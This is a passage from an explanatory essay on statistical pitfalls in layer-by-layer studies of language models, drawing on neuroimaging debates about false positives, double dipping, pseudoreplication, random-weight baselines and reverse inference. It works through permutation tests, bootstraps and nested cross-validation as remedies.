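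Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, defended AFNI, which they maintain. They repeated some of the simulations and called the original paper's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because it concentrated on the highest error rates, while typical settings produced much lower ones. Flandin and Friston argued in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the cluster test fails only with a lenient entry threshold, where the theory was known to be unreliable. They therefore accepted the main result but disputed how widely it applies. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) noted in a commentary that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the images.

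Other critics thought the pretend tasks were unrealistic. Everyone had the same imaginary schedule, so the "false" positives might reflect something people really did at the same moments. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) therefore used two pretend tasks and gave each person a different random schedule, but the error rates did not fall. It also found that a stricter significance level helped less than it should. False positives at the 1 percent level should be one fifth as common as at the 5 percent level, but they were 69 percent as common, so even a very small p-value can be misleading if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

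The permutation test also produced too many false positives when it was used to test whether a single group showed activity, especially in scans from Oulu in Finland. Many of these came from a large vein at the top of the head, whose signal happened to match the pretend task in many people. Removing such artefacts from the data and using a two-sided test brought the rate back to normal. The vein did not cause this problem in comparisons between two groups, because both groups had it.

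Even a valid test leaves many decisions to the researcher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, cites a study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) in which research groups analysed the same brain imaging data to answer the same question and got different results.

Layer studies involve similar decisions. A researcher can measure the last token or average over all tokens, include the instruction or leave it out, divide by the mean or not, and drop extreme values or keep them. These four choices alone allow 16 profiles from the same activations. If the researcher looks at several profiles and publishes the clearest, the number of tests is several times the number of layers.

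### From voxels to layers

A model has far fewer layers than a brain image has voxels, but enough to cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher compares right and wrong answers at each of 32 layers, using a threshold of 0.05, and the answers do not really differ anywhere. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

*1 − 0.95³² = 0.81*

If 32 layers were each tested at a threshold of 0.05 and none had a real effect, an average of 1.6 layers would pass by chance. Testing attention heads separately would produce more false positives. In a model with 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, about 51 of the 1,024 heads would pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 32 layers lowers the threshold to about 0.0016.

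But the layers are not independent, since each one reads the residual stream and adds to it. Suppose the 32 layers form eight blocks of four, and the layers within a block always give the same result. The chance of at least one false positive falls to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. But every false positive now covers four consecutive layers, which looks much more convincing than a result in a single layer.

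A researcher who treated those four layers as independent would calculate the chance of all four passing as 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, but the real chance for any given block is 1 in 20. A run of significant layers is therefore one finding spread over several layers, like a cluster on a brain map. Its length means little unless the researcher knows how long such runs are when there is no effect.

Real layers do not form neat blocks, and neighbouring layers may be more similar at some depths than at others, much as noise is smoother in some parts of the brain than in others. The error rate of a rule such as "at least three significant layers in a row" would then vary across the same model.

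### How many independent observations there are

Counting neighbouring layers as separate confirmations is a form of pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes this as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In one example, researchers divide ten rats into two groups and test each rat on three days. If they treat the 30 results as coming from 30 rats, the difference between the groups is significant (p = 0.045). With the correct count of ten, the same test statistic gives p = 0.069.

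In a second, more extreme example, researchers measure two rats ten times each to find out whether the population average differs from 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0000003, while using one average per rat gives 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more times makes the estimates for those rats more precise but adds no information about other rats. Lazic found pseudoreplication in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent.

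*SYMLoc* (Lamba et al.) reports a correlation above 0.8 between the profiles of different models, and this result has the same problem. A standard significance test treats every layer as an independent observation, so with 26 layers, as in Gemma-2-2B, a correlation of 0.8 has a p-value of about one in a million. But a curve that starts high and then settles at a lower level may contain only as much information as a few independent observations. With five, the p-value would be about 0.10.

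Two profiles that both fall steadily with depth correlate almost perfectly, even if they fall for different reasons. *SYMLoc* also gave its models the same questions, so any effect of prompt length or word position would be similar across their profiles.

How many independent observations a study has depends on its claim. Each question usually counts as one if the claim is about how a single model answers questions. If the claim is about transformers in general, each model counts as one, and the four models plotted in *SYMLoc* come from only two families. Adding questions makes each model's profile more precise but doesn't increase the number of models.

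The same applies to paraphrases of a question, or to several tokens from one prompt. If a study has N measurements, with m from each question, their effective number for estimating an average is roughly:

*N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here ρ measures how similar the measurements from one question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A researcher who writes ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions has 1,000 measurements. These provide as much information as about 182 independent measurements if ρ is 0.5, and as much as 100 if ρ is 1.

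### A permutation test for a whole layer profile

A permutation test can handle both problems, the number of layers and the similarity between them. Suppose a model with 32 layers has answered 200 different questions, half of them correctly, and the researcher has one number per layer for each answer. The test then has five steps:

1. At each layer, take the difference between the average for wrong answers and the average for right answers, divide it by its standard error and ignore the sign. Write down the largest of the 32 values. Suppose it is 3.4, at layer 14.
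2. Shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the 200 answers, but keep all 32 numbers for each answer together.
3. Repeat the first step with the shuffled labels and write down the largest value, whichever layer it comes from.
4. Do this 999 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Count how many of the 999 values are at least 3.4. If there are 11, the p-value is (1 + 11) / (999 + 1) = 0.012.

Shuffling removes any real link between activity and whether the answer is correct, but it preserves the similarity between layers because it moves each answer's profile as a whole. Taking the largest value from each shuffle accounts for the search across layers, since the real peak is then compared with the largest peaks that arise by chance at any depth.

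A researcher can also use the value that only 5 percent of the shuffled peaks exceed as a threshold for individual layers. This threshold would be about 3.2 standard errors if the 32 layers were independent, and about 2.7 if they formed eight blocks of identical layers. The researcher doesn't need to know how similar the layers are, because the shuffled peaks already reflect it.

The test's reliability depends on how the researcher shuffles the labels. If several answers come from the same question and share a label, the researcher must move their labels together. If wrong answers tend to follow longer prompts, the test may detect prompt length, so the researcher should shuffle only among prompts of similar length. A researcher who has tried three statistics should take the largest value across all 96 combinations of statistic and layer.

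A significant peak at layer 14 shows that right and wrong answers differ there by more than chance would explain, but not that they differ more at layer 14 than at layer 13 or 15.

*SYMLoc* does not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it has no such labels to shuffle. A different null distribution could come from replacing "not" in each prompt with another word at a similar position and recomputing the profile many times. If the peak at layers 2 to 4 also appeared for arbitrary words, it would not be specific to negation.

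### What probes find in an untrained network

Shuffling labels can show that activations contain information about the labels, but not whether the model helped produce that information or it was already in the input text. To find out, researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained network.

Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then broke the activity at each layer into its main directions of variation and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive or negative. Several combinations of layer and direction had p-values below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive a correction. A simple probe of the untrained network also predicted the sentiment better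 than guessing.

The probe can succeed on an untrained network because random weights still turn each word into its own vector. The average over a sentence is therefore something like an unordered list of its words. A probe trained on these averages can learn that the vector for "awful" tends to come with bad reviews.

In their appendix, Méloux and colleagues turn this into a significance test. They apply the same method to many copies of the network with different random weights and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. With B random copies, the p-value is:

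*p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)*

This formula is the same as the permutation test's, but with random networks in place of shuffled labels. It was tried on three tasks, with 100 random networks for each task.

The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. At a threshold of 0.05, this means that at each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might reveal a real difference there.

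The test for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, used 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of the trained model did better than its untrained copies. The choice of baseline therefore changes which layers seem to process grammar. Nearly all of them do when compared with always guessing the most common category, but only the middle layers do when compared with untrained networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model called Pythia-160M. The researchers randomised its layers but kept the learned vectors for the tokens. Before the first layer, those vectors explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38 percent after passing through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly larger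 than chance.

An untrained network's layer profile thus need not be flat. In the geography task, it sloped downwards. If a trained model's profile stayed level, its layers would seem to add nothing, even though they preserved information that random layers lose. The difference between the trained and untrained profiles is more informative than the height of either.

The test takes little compute because the random copies need no training. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or 0.048. Testing 32 layers separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 639 copies. It is easier to measure every layer against the random average at the same depth, then take the largest value across layers for each copy, as in the permutation test.

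### If the information is really there

The dead salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so its apparent activity was noise, and a second scan would probably have shown it in different voxels. A randomly initialised BERT, however, does contain information about the review it is processing, so a probe that finds this information should also work on new reviews. On this view, the result is a false positive only if someone claims that the network learned to compute sentiment.

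The objection is correct, and Méloux and colleagues accept much of it. They note that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token vectors and "survives a pass through random layers". In their view, guessing is the wrong baseline because comparing a result with it mixes what the model computes with what was already in the input. They also distinguish errors of estimation, such as failing to correct for multiple tests, from a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims. The salmon result is an error of estimation, and correcting for multiple tests removes it. That correction can't remove the information from an untrained network, because the information isn't noise.

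If a probe works as well on random weights as on trained ones, that matters little for a hallucination detector, which only has to work on new answers. But such a probe provides no evidence that layer 15 contributes to a failure, and anyone who claims that the failure begins there needs that evidence.

Outperforming random weights is still "a low bar", as Méloux and colleagues write. Training changes almost everything about a network, so the comparison can show that training made a difference but may not show which computation it created. They therefore suggest more specific nulls. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that part of the network matters, and partly trained versions can show when a property appears. Researchers can also rotate the activations at random, which scrambles individual neurons but preserves distances and angles. Rotation is useful for checking claims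 about single neurons but much less useful for checking linear probes, most of which perform equally well afterwards. Méloux and colleagues consider it a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, which better statistics alone will not solve.

Hallucination is harder to test this way because a model with random weights writes gibberish, not false answers, but it can still process existing text. Aiersilan's probe separated true from made-up answers in HaluEval almost perfectly. Running the same answers through randomly initialised copies of Llama would show how much of that success comes from the wording alone. If made-up answers are typically longer, for example, a probe might pick them out even when the language model is untrained.

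The result of such a test is partly predictable for *SYMLoc*. Attention is close to uniform with the small random weights that are usual before training, so an untrained model should have a nearly flat profile, like the uniform model discussed earlier. If the trained models' peak at layers 2 to 4 rose well above that level, training must have shaped how those layers attend to "not". The test would not show whether that attention causes wrong answers, because training also shaped the attention that leads to correct answers.

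## Choosing a layer and measuring it on the same data

A permutation test can show that right and wrong answers differ somewhere in a network by more than chance would explain. Researchers usually also want to report how large the difference is, and they take the figure from the layer where it was largest. That figure is too high on average, because the layer stood out partly through a real difference and partly through noise that increased the measured difference in this sample and won't recur in a new one.

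Double dipping, or circular analysis, is neuroscientists' term for using the same data to select a brain region and to measure the effect in it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows with two examples how badly this can mislead.

### How random numbers passed a decoding test

In the first example, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects. In one task they judged whether each object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant. The researchers tested whether they could identify the object's category and the task from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They used all the data to select every voxel in the region that distinguished any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified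 both the category and the task with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Then they replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results. Splitting the runs did not prevent this because they had already used the test runs to select voxels. Some voxels will show the same pattern in both halves of the data by chance, and the selection step had favoured those voxels. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding fell to about 75 percent and remained significant. The first analysis had made the two findings look equally strong, although the task result was an artefact and the category result was real but exaggerated.

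The second example is closer to everyday practice. The researchers simulated a brain in which 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C or D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for multiple comparisons, and then compared A with B inside it. The true difference between A and B was zero, so a test at the 0.05 level should have been significant in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be included if noise had raised their response to A, so the region as a whole seemed to prefer A. The correction ensured that the region was really active, but it didn't remove this bias from measurements inside the region.

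Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because a main claim might not depend on the circular analysis and the distortion might be small. But they called circularity "the error that beautifies results", because it makes the data seem to fit the hypothesis better and so helps a paper get published.

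### The dispute over "puzzlingly high" correlations

The same year, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, accused a whole field of this error. An earlier version circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another had reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and activity in a visual area.

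Vul and colleagues thought such numbers were too high to be true. Noise weakens correlations, so two noisy measurements cannot be expected to correlate perfectly even if the things they measure do. The limit depends on their reliability, which is how well each measurement agrees with itself when repeated:

*highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the scan) = √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75*

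Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been calculated, and received answers for 53. For 28 of them, the researchers had correlated the personality measure with activity at every voxel, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues applied this method to simulated noise from ten people with 10,000 voxels each, and obtained correlations of about 0.8. They also applied it to 3,315 stocks, selecting those whose prices had correlated with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, over ten trading days, and found a correlation of −0.87 between the temperature and those prices.

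Several of the criticised researchers objected. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that their method has only one inferential step, which tests every voxel for a nonzero correlation and corrects for the number of tests. They said the correlation they report afterwards only describes the voxels that passed.

In a *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected map is a valid way to find regions. But they showed that researchers had also interpreted the size of the correlations. One paper had claimed that brain activity explained 74 percent of the variation in a trait, compared with 16 percent for a questionnaire. According to the reply, the critics conceded that the correlations were inflated. The two sides still disagreed about how inflated they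 were and whether their size mattered. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis with separate data, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, reducing the share of variation explained from 66 to 31 percent.

Another commentator, Yarkoni, put more of the blame on small samples. Vul and colleagues confirmed that the largest correlations came from the smallest studies, even among those that had not double dipped. When researchers publish only significant results, a small study has to find a large effect to be published, so published effects can be exaggerated even when researchers use separate data.

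Some later studies followed the advice from the dispute. *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* (2018) cites it and reports selecting a brain region "blind" to the correlation of interest. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) searched half of its scans for areas whose volume was related to ideology, publicly registered its predictions, and tested them on the other half. The first half suggested a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex, but the second half did not confirm it. The error hasn't disappeared, though. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) still includes it, under the name "circular analysis".

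### The best of 32 layers

Researchers make the same error when they probe every layer on one test set and report the best score. Suppose the test set has 200 answers, half of them right, and the activations contain no information about which are right. Every probe is then guessing. Its expected accuracy is 50 percent, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent values lies on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean:

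*expected best accuracy = 50% + 2.07 × 3.5% ≈ 57%*

A layer picked in advance would reach 57 percent only about 3 times in 100, so the result would look significant to anyone who did not know about the other 31 layers. The inflation grows with the number of places searched and shrinks with the size of the test set:

| Independent probes compared | 50 test answers | 200 test answers | 1,000 test answers |
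|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 32 (one per layer) | 65% | 57% | 53% |
| 1,024 (one per attention head) | 73% | 61% | 55% |

The similarity between neighbouring layers reduces the inflation, because their probes tend to make mistakes on the same answers, which leaves fewer separate chances of a high accuracy by luck. In the earlier example of eight blocks of identical layers, the expected best accuracy would be 55 percent, as in the first row. If instead every pair of layers had the same correlation ρ between their errors, the excess over 50 percent would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the excess, bringing the expected best accuracy to just under 54 percent.

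Inflation also occurs when the signal is real. If all 32 layors had a true accuracy of 80 percent and independent errors, the highest measured accuracy on 200 answers would be about 86 percent. Inflation would be much smaller if one layer were far better than the others, because that layer would nearly always be chosen regardless of noise.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in networks trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They probed the internal stages of six models on three datasets, with both trained and random weights, for a total of 36 combinations. For each combination, they compared the best test score of any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on separate validation data. Choosing the stage on validation data gave a test score that was lower by 0.034 on average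 and by 0.191 in the worst case. Some of this drop may instead come from using a small validation set, which can lead to choosing a stage that really is worse.

The choice of data for selecting a stage also changed conclusions about depth. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage seemed to beat the output stage when the researchers selected it on the test data, but did worse when they selected it on the validation data. In 11 combinations, an intermediate stage still beat the output stage when selected on the validation data. The largest of these advantages, 0.202, also appeared in an untrained copy of the network, so it came from the network's design and not from training.

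### An inflated score and an unstable peak

Double dipping inflates the score at the best layer. The best layer may also change from one sample to the next, and either problem can occur without the other. For example, when neighbouring layers are equally good and make nearly the same mistakes, the best score is hardly inflated, but which layer scores highest is almost random.

For example, Aiersilan trained hallucination probes for each benchmark on 70 percent of 400 answers, keeping 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. Aiersilan chose the layer with the highest average AUROC as the "best block" and reported that same average as the result, but could have used the validation answers to choose the layer instead. The scores, between 0.904 and 1, are too high to be explained by how the layer was chosen. Aiersilan also estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower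 the average AUROC by at most 0.02, although that estimate comes from the same results.

The paper gives little evidence that any particular layer is best at distinguishing true answers from false ones. On HaluEval, the best layer for Llama-3.1-8B was 15, but a slightly more complex probe scored about 0.998 at every layer from roughly 12 to 24. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was 19 for the linear probe and 25 for the more complex one, with scores of 0.997 and 0.998.

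Choosing the peak on separate validation data does not make it stable. Jeon and colleagues found that the advantage of one trained model over its untrained copy was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because several stages had almost equal validation scores and a different one had the highest score each time.

One layer can outperform another by chance. Suppose the probe at layer 14 classifies 160 of 200 answers correctly and the probe at layer 15 classifies 156 correctly. The two probes disagree on 12 answers, and the layer 14 probe is right on eight of them and the layer 15 probe on four. If the probes were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 39 percent of the time.

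### Bootstrapping the position of the peak

Comparing layers two at a time becomes tedious with 32 of them. A bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data, can show how firmly the data place the peak:

1. From the 200 test answers, draw 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep the results from all 32 layers together for each answer.
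2. Calculate the accuracy of every layer on this new sample and note the best.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each layer wins.

Suppose layer 14 wins 380 times, layer 15 wins 290 times, layer 13 wins 170 times, layer 16 wins 110 times, and the other layers share the remaining 50 wins. Layers 13 to 16 then account for 95 percent of the wins. The researcher can report a peak around these layers, but has no good reason to single out layer 14.

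The counts are biased towards the layer that won in the original data, because every resample is drawn from those data and shares their noise. If two layers are equally good, the one that happened to win in the original data will win about 75 percent of the resamples on average, so a layer with that share may be no better than its rival.

If the test set contains a right and a wrong answer to each question, the researcher should resample whole questions. This version of the bootstrap also leaves the trained probes unchanged, so it doesn't account for how different training data might have moved the peak. To account for this, the researcher can also resample the training answers and retrain the probes. The researcher must split the data into training and test sets before resampling, or copies of the same answer may end up in both sets.

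### Choosing the layer on other data

The simplest remedy for an inflated score is to select the layer on one set of questions and measure it on another. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes at all 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data, which means repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest. It then selects the earliest layer with the highest AUROC and measures that layer's performance on separate evaluation sets. The paper points out that the choice of layer therefore cannot bias the evaluation.

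Holding out data is expensive when there are only 200 answers. Nested cross-validation uses them more efficiently:

1. Divide the answers into five groups of 40 and set one group aside.
2. Within the other 160, cross-validate a probe at every layer and select the best layer.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all 160 answers and test it on the 40.
4. Repeat this with each of the other groups set aside, and average the five scores.

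With five rounds of cross-validation in the second step, this requires training about 800 small probes, but the language model only has to process each answer once. A common shortcut, running ordinary cross-validation at each layer and reporting the highest average, is still double dipping because the same groups are used to choose the layer and to score it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that researchers must repeat the selection in every round.

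The average describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than any one layer. If the five chosen layers are close together, such as 14, 14, 15, 13 and 14, the results support a region of the network. If they are scattered, such as 9, 27, 14, 22 and 15, the probe may still be a good detector, but the researcher shouldn't name a layer.

A researcher can also select the layer with a statistic that ignores whether answers are right or wrong, such as the layer's average activity. This works only if the statistic gives every answer equal weight. Suppose there are 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the researcher averages each group separately and picks the layer where the mean of the two averages is highest. The average for the wrong answers is three times as noisy, so noise has probably raised it in the chosen layer, and wrong answers will seem to produce more activity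 than right ones. Averaging all 1,000 answers together removes this bias if both groups vary equally. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar approach for EEG, where researchers often choose a time window after looking at the recordings.

Researchers can also fix a band of layers in advance, as an audio study described later did before patching. *SYMLoc* identified layers 2 to 4 after its profiles peaked there, and that band would be a legitimate choice for a test on new questions. However, a band from one study may not suit the next. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) compared layers for detecting hallucinations in three Qwen3 models that had 28, 36 and 64 layers. The typical best layer was 7 to 11 layers from the end when the researchers grouped the results by model, but 3 to 15 layers from the end when they grouped them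 by dataset.

A poor choice of layers may not matter much, however. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) selected "critical" layers with a formula and trained hallucination detectors on them. It later tested ten randomly chosen layers in one of the models. With all four detector designs, the random layers did as well as the selected ones or better on the main measures. The paper tried only one random set, but the result suggests the selected layers were not special. Anyone who claims that a layer is special could make the same comparison with many random sets.

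Even a layer selected on separate data can fail on different material. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the usual validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two detectors, far earlier than for the others. At these layers, the two detectors performed close to chance on most evaluations. A second selection method picked layers 22 and 36 for them, and the paper reports results for both the early and later layers. The later layers were not reliably better. Layer 22 scored 0.862 on one evaluation and 0.170 on another.

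Using separate data to choose a layer and to measure it protects only against noise. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) distinguishes circular analyses of noise, whose results do not replicate, from circular analyses of knowledge, which rediscover something already known under a new name. Results of the second kind can replicate perfectly. For instance, a probe that relies on prompt length may do best at a similar layer in both halves of a dataset and score well on both.

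## Inferring a process from a signal in a layer

Researchers can misinterpret a signal that has passed every statistical test. Suppose attention to "not" in an early layer differs between wrong and right answers, and the difference holds up on new questions. A researcher who concludes that the model mishandled the negation is reasoning backwards from the measurement to a process that nobody observed. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. In forward inference, they start with a known task, such as reading, and look for the brain regions that respond to it.

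### Broca's area and language

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference. In one of his examples, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine. Other studies had found activity in the striatum during rewards, so the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. The conclusion would follow logically only if the striatum responded to nothing but reward.

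Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to calculate how much:

*P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]*

P(process) is the prior, the probability that the task involves the process before anyone looks at the scan. The result is the posterior, the probability after seeing that the region is active.

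His test case was Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe with a long association with language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity within a 20-millimetre cube in this region:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5 percent). With a prior of 0.5:

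*P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69*

Activity in Broca's area therefore raises the probability of language from 50 to 69 percent. The ratio of the two rates, 19.1 to 8.5, is called the Bayes factor and is about 2.3. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, and one above 10 is strong. Pessoa (2014) notes in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* that the area's historical link with language made this a favourable case for reverse inference.

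The prior of 0.5 was only an illustration. Language comparisons made up 27 percent of the database, and with that prior the posterior is 45 percent, which matches the table, where 166 of the 365 comparisons that activated the region concerned language. Finding the region inactive is even less informative. Broca's area was inactive in 81 percent of the language comparisons, so its inactivity lowers a 50 percent prior probability of language only to 47 percent.

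These counts depend on which experiments researchers chose to run and publish. They also depend on BrainMap's categories, such as "language" and "memory", which are much broader than the processes in psychological theories.

### Why busy regions reveal little

A region is selective for a process if it responds to that process much more often than to others. Selectivity depends partly on the size of the region. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres. With a prior of 50 percent, the posteriors would be 82 and 63 percent. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube.

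In the slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes claims from "This Is Your Brain on Politics", a November 2007 *New York Times* opinion article about voters whose brains were scanned while they looked at presidential candidates. Pictures of Fred Thompson increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, which the article linked to empathy. People who disliked John Edwards showed more activity in the insula, which the article interpreted as disgust. The left inferior frontal cortex also includes Broca's area, which is involved in language, so the same reasoning could have led to the conclusion that Thompson made voters think of words.

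Three days later, the newspaper printed a letter from 17 neuroscientists, including Poldrack. They explained that most brain regions are involved in many mental states. The amygdala, which the article had treated as a marker of anxiety, also responds to arousal and positive emotions. The scientists also objected that the results had apparently not gone through peer review and that the article gave too little detail to evaluate them.

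In 2011, another opinion article in the newspaper reported activity in the insula when 16 people heard or saw a ringing iPhone, which the writer interpreted as love. Poldrack and 44 colleagues replied that the insula is active in as many as one-third of all brain imaging studies.

That base rate limits what activity in the insula can reveal. Bayes' rule can also take this form:

*P(love | active) = P(love) × P(active | love) / P(active)*

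If the insula is active in a third of comparable experiments, P(active) is 1/3. P(active | love) cannot exceed 1, so observing activity can at most triple the probability of love. A researcher who thought there was a 10 percent chance that a ringing phone evokes love could raise that estimate to 30 percent at most.

### Defences of reverse inference

The base rate of one-third comes from all kinds of experiments, but a researcher usually knows which task people were doing. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, therefore proposed calculating selectivity within a single task. For example, a region might respond to reading, pain and finger movements. Although it isn't selective in general, its activity is good evidence of reading if people read silently, lie still and feel no pain.

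Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted this analysis. He had already written in 2006 that reverse inference could help researchers discover new hypotheses. But he objected that researchers rarely have earlier data from nearly the same task. They usually turn to reverse inference when they don't know what to expect.

The philosopher Edouard Machery suggested in 2014 that researchers compare two specific hypotheses, which avoids the need for a prior. Suppose a region is active in 60 percent of memory tasks, 10 percent of imagery tasks and 60 percent of all other tasks. Its activity is almost no help in telling whether a task involves memory. But if memory and imagery are the only plausible explanations, activity favours memory by six to one. The method's weakness is that the true explanation may be neither of the two.

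Other researchers hoped that whole networks of regions would be more selective than single regions. Pessoa expects some improvement, but not a one-to-one match between networks and functions, because networks overlap and take part in several functions too.

### What large-scale decoding achieved

In *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011) automated the counting that Poldrack had done for Broca's area. Their program, Neurosynth, extracted 100,953 locations of brain activity from 3,489 papers and recorded which words each paper used often. A paper that used "pain" more than once per thousand words counted as a pain study. For any location in the brain, Neurosynth could then estimate how often pain studies reported activity there, and how likely a study reporting activity there was to be about pain.

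The answers often differed. Some frontal regions were consistently active in studies of pain and emotion, but they were active even more often in other studies, so activity there made it less likely that a study was about pain or emotion.

Yarkoni and colleagues also tested whether the program could identify what people had been doing from 281 individual brain maps. It correctly classified 94 percent of the working memory maps, 70 percent of the emotion maps and 65 percent of the pain maps, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It also wrongly classified about 20 percent of the other maps as working memory, but only 2 percent of the non-pain maps as pain. By these figures, about 70 percent of its "working memory" answers and about 93 percent of its "pain" answers were correct. A "pain" answer was therefore stronger evidence than a "working memory" answer, although the program missed more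 of the pain maps.

When the program chose between two psychological terms from a set of 25, it was right 72 percent of the time on average. It could not distinguish "executive" from "working memory", which researchers use in much the same contexts.

Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, worked from the original scans instead of published coordinates. They used data from 837 people in 30 studies and labelled 196 experimental conditions with terms such as "faces", "words" and "right hand". They repeatedly held out three studies, trained a decoder on the rest and tested it on those three. The decoder could identify the terms even in tasks that were new to it. A decoder that had only learned the quirks of particular experiments would fail this test. But most of the terms described what people saw, heard or did, and only a few,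 such as "language" and "calculation", described higher-level mental processes.

Neurosynth also led to a new dispute about selectivity. In 2015, Lieberman and Eisenberger used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, critics objected that they had mainly compared pain with three other groups of terms, so the best explanation might have been left out. Critics also objected that they had compared z-scores, which measure how firmly the data establish an association, instead of posterior probabilities. A weak association can have a high z-score if there are enough studies. Yarkoni, in *Still not selective*, argued that nothing about Neurosynth supported Lieberman and Eisenberger's main conclusions.

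Neurosynth's posteriors also assume a prior of 50 percent for every term, although 3.5 percent of the studies mention pain and 16 percent mention memory. Suppose activity in a region has a Bayes factor of 4 for both terms. Neurosynth would report a posterior of 80 percent for each, but with the actual frequencies as priors, the posteriors would be 13 percent for pain and 43 percent for memory. Even these priors reflect how often neuroscientists study pain and memory, not how often people feel pain or remember things. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues, 2017) later introduced a decoder that can use prior information about the context.

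### Why better decoding does not settle function

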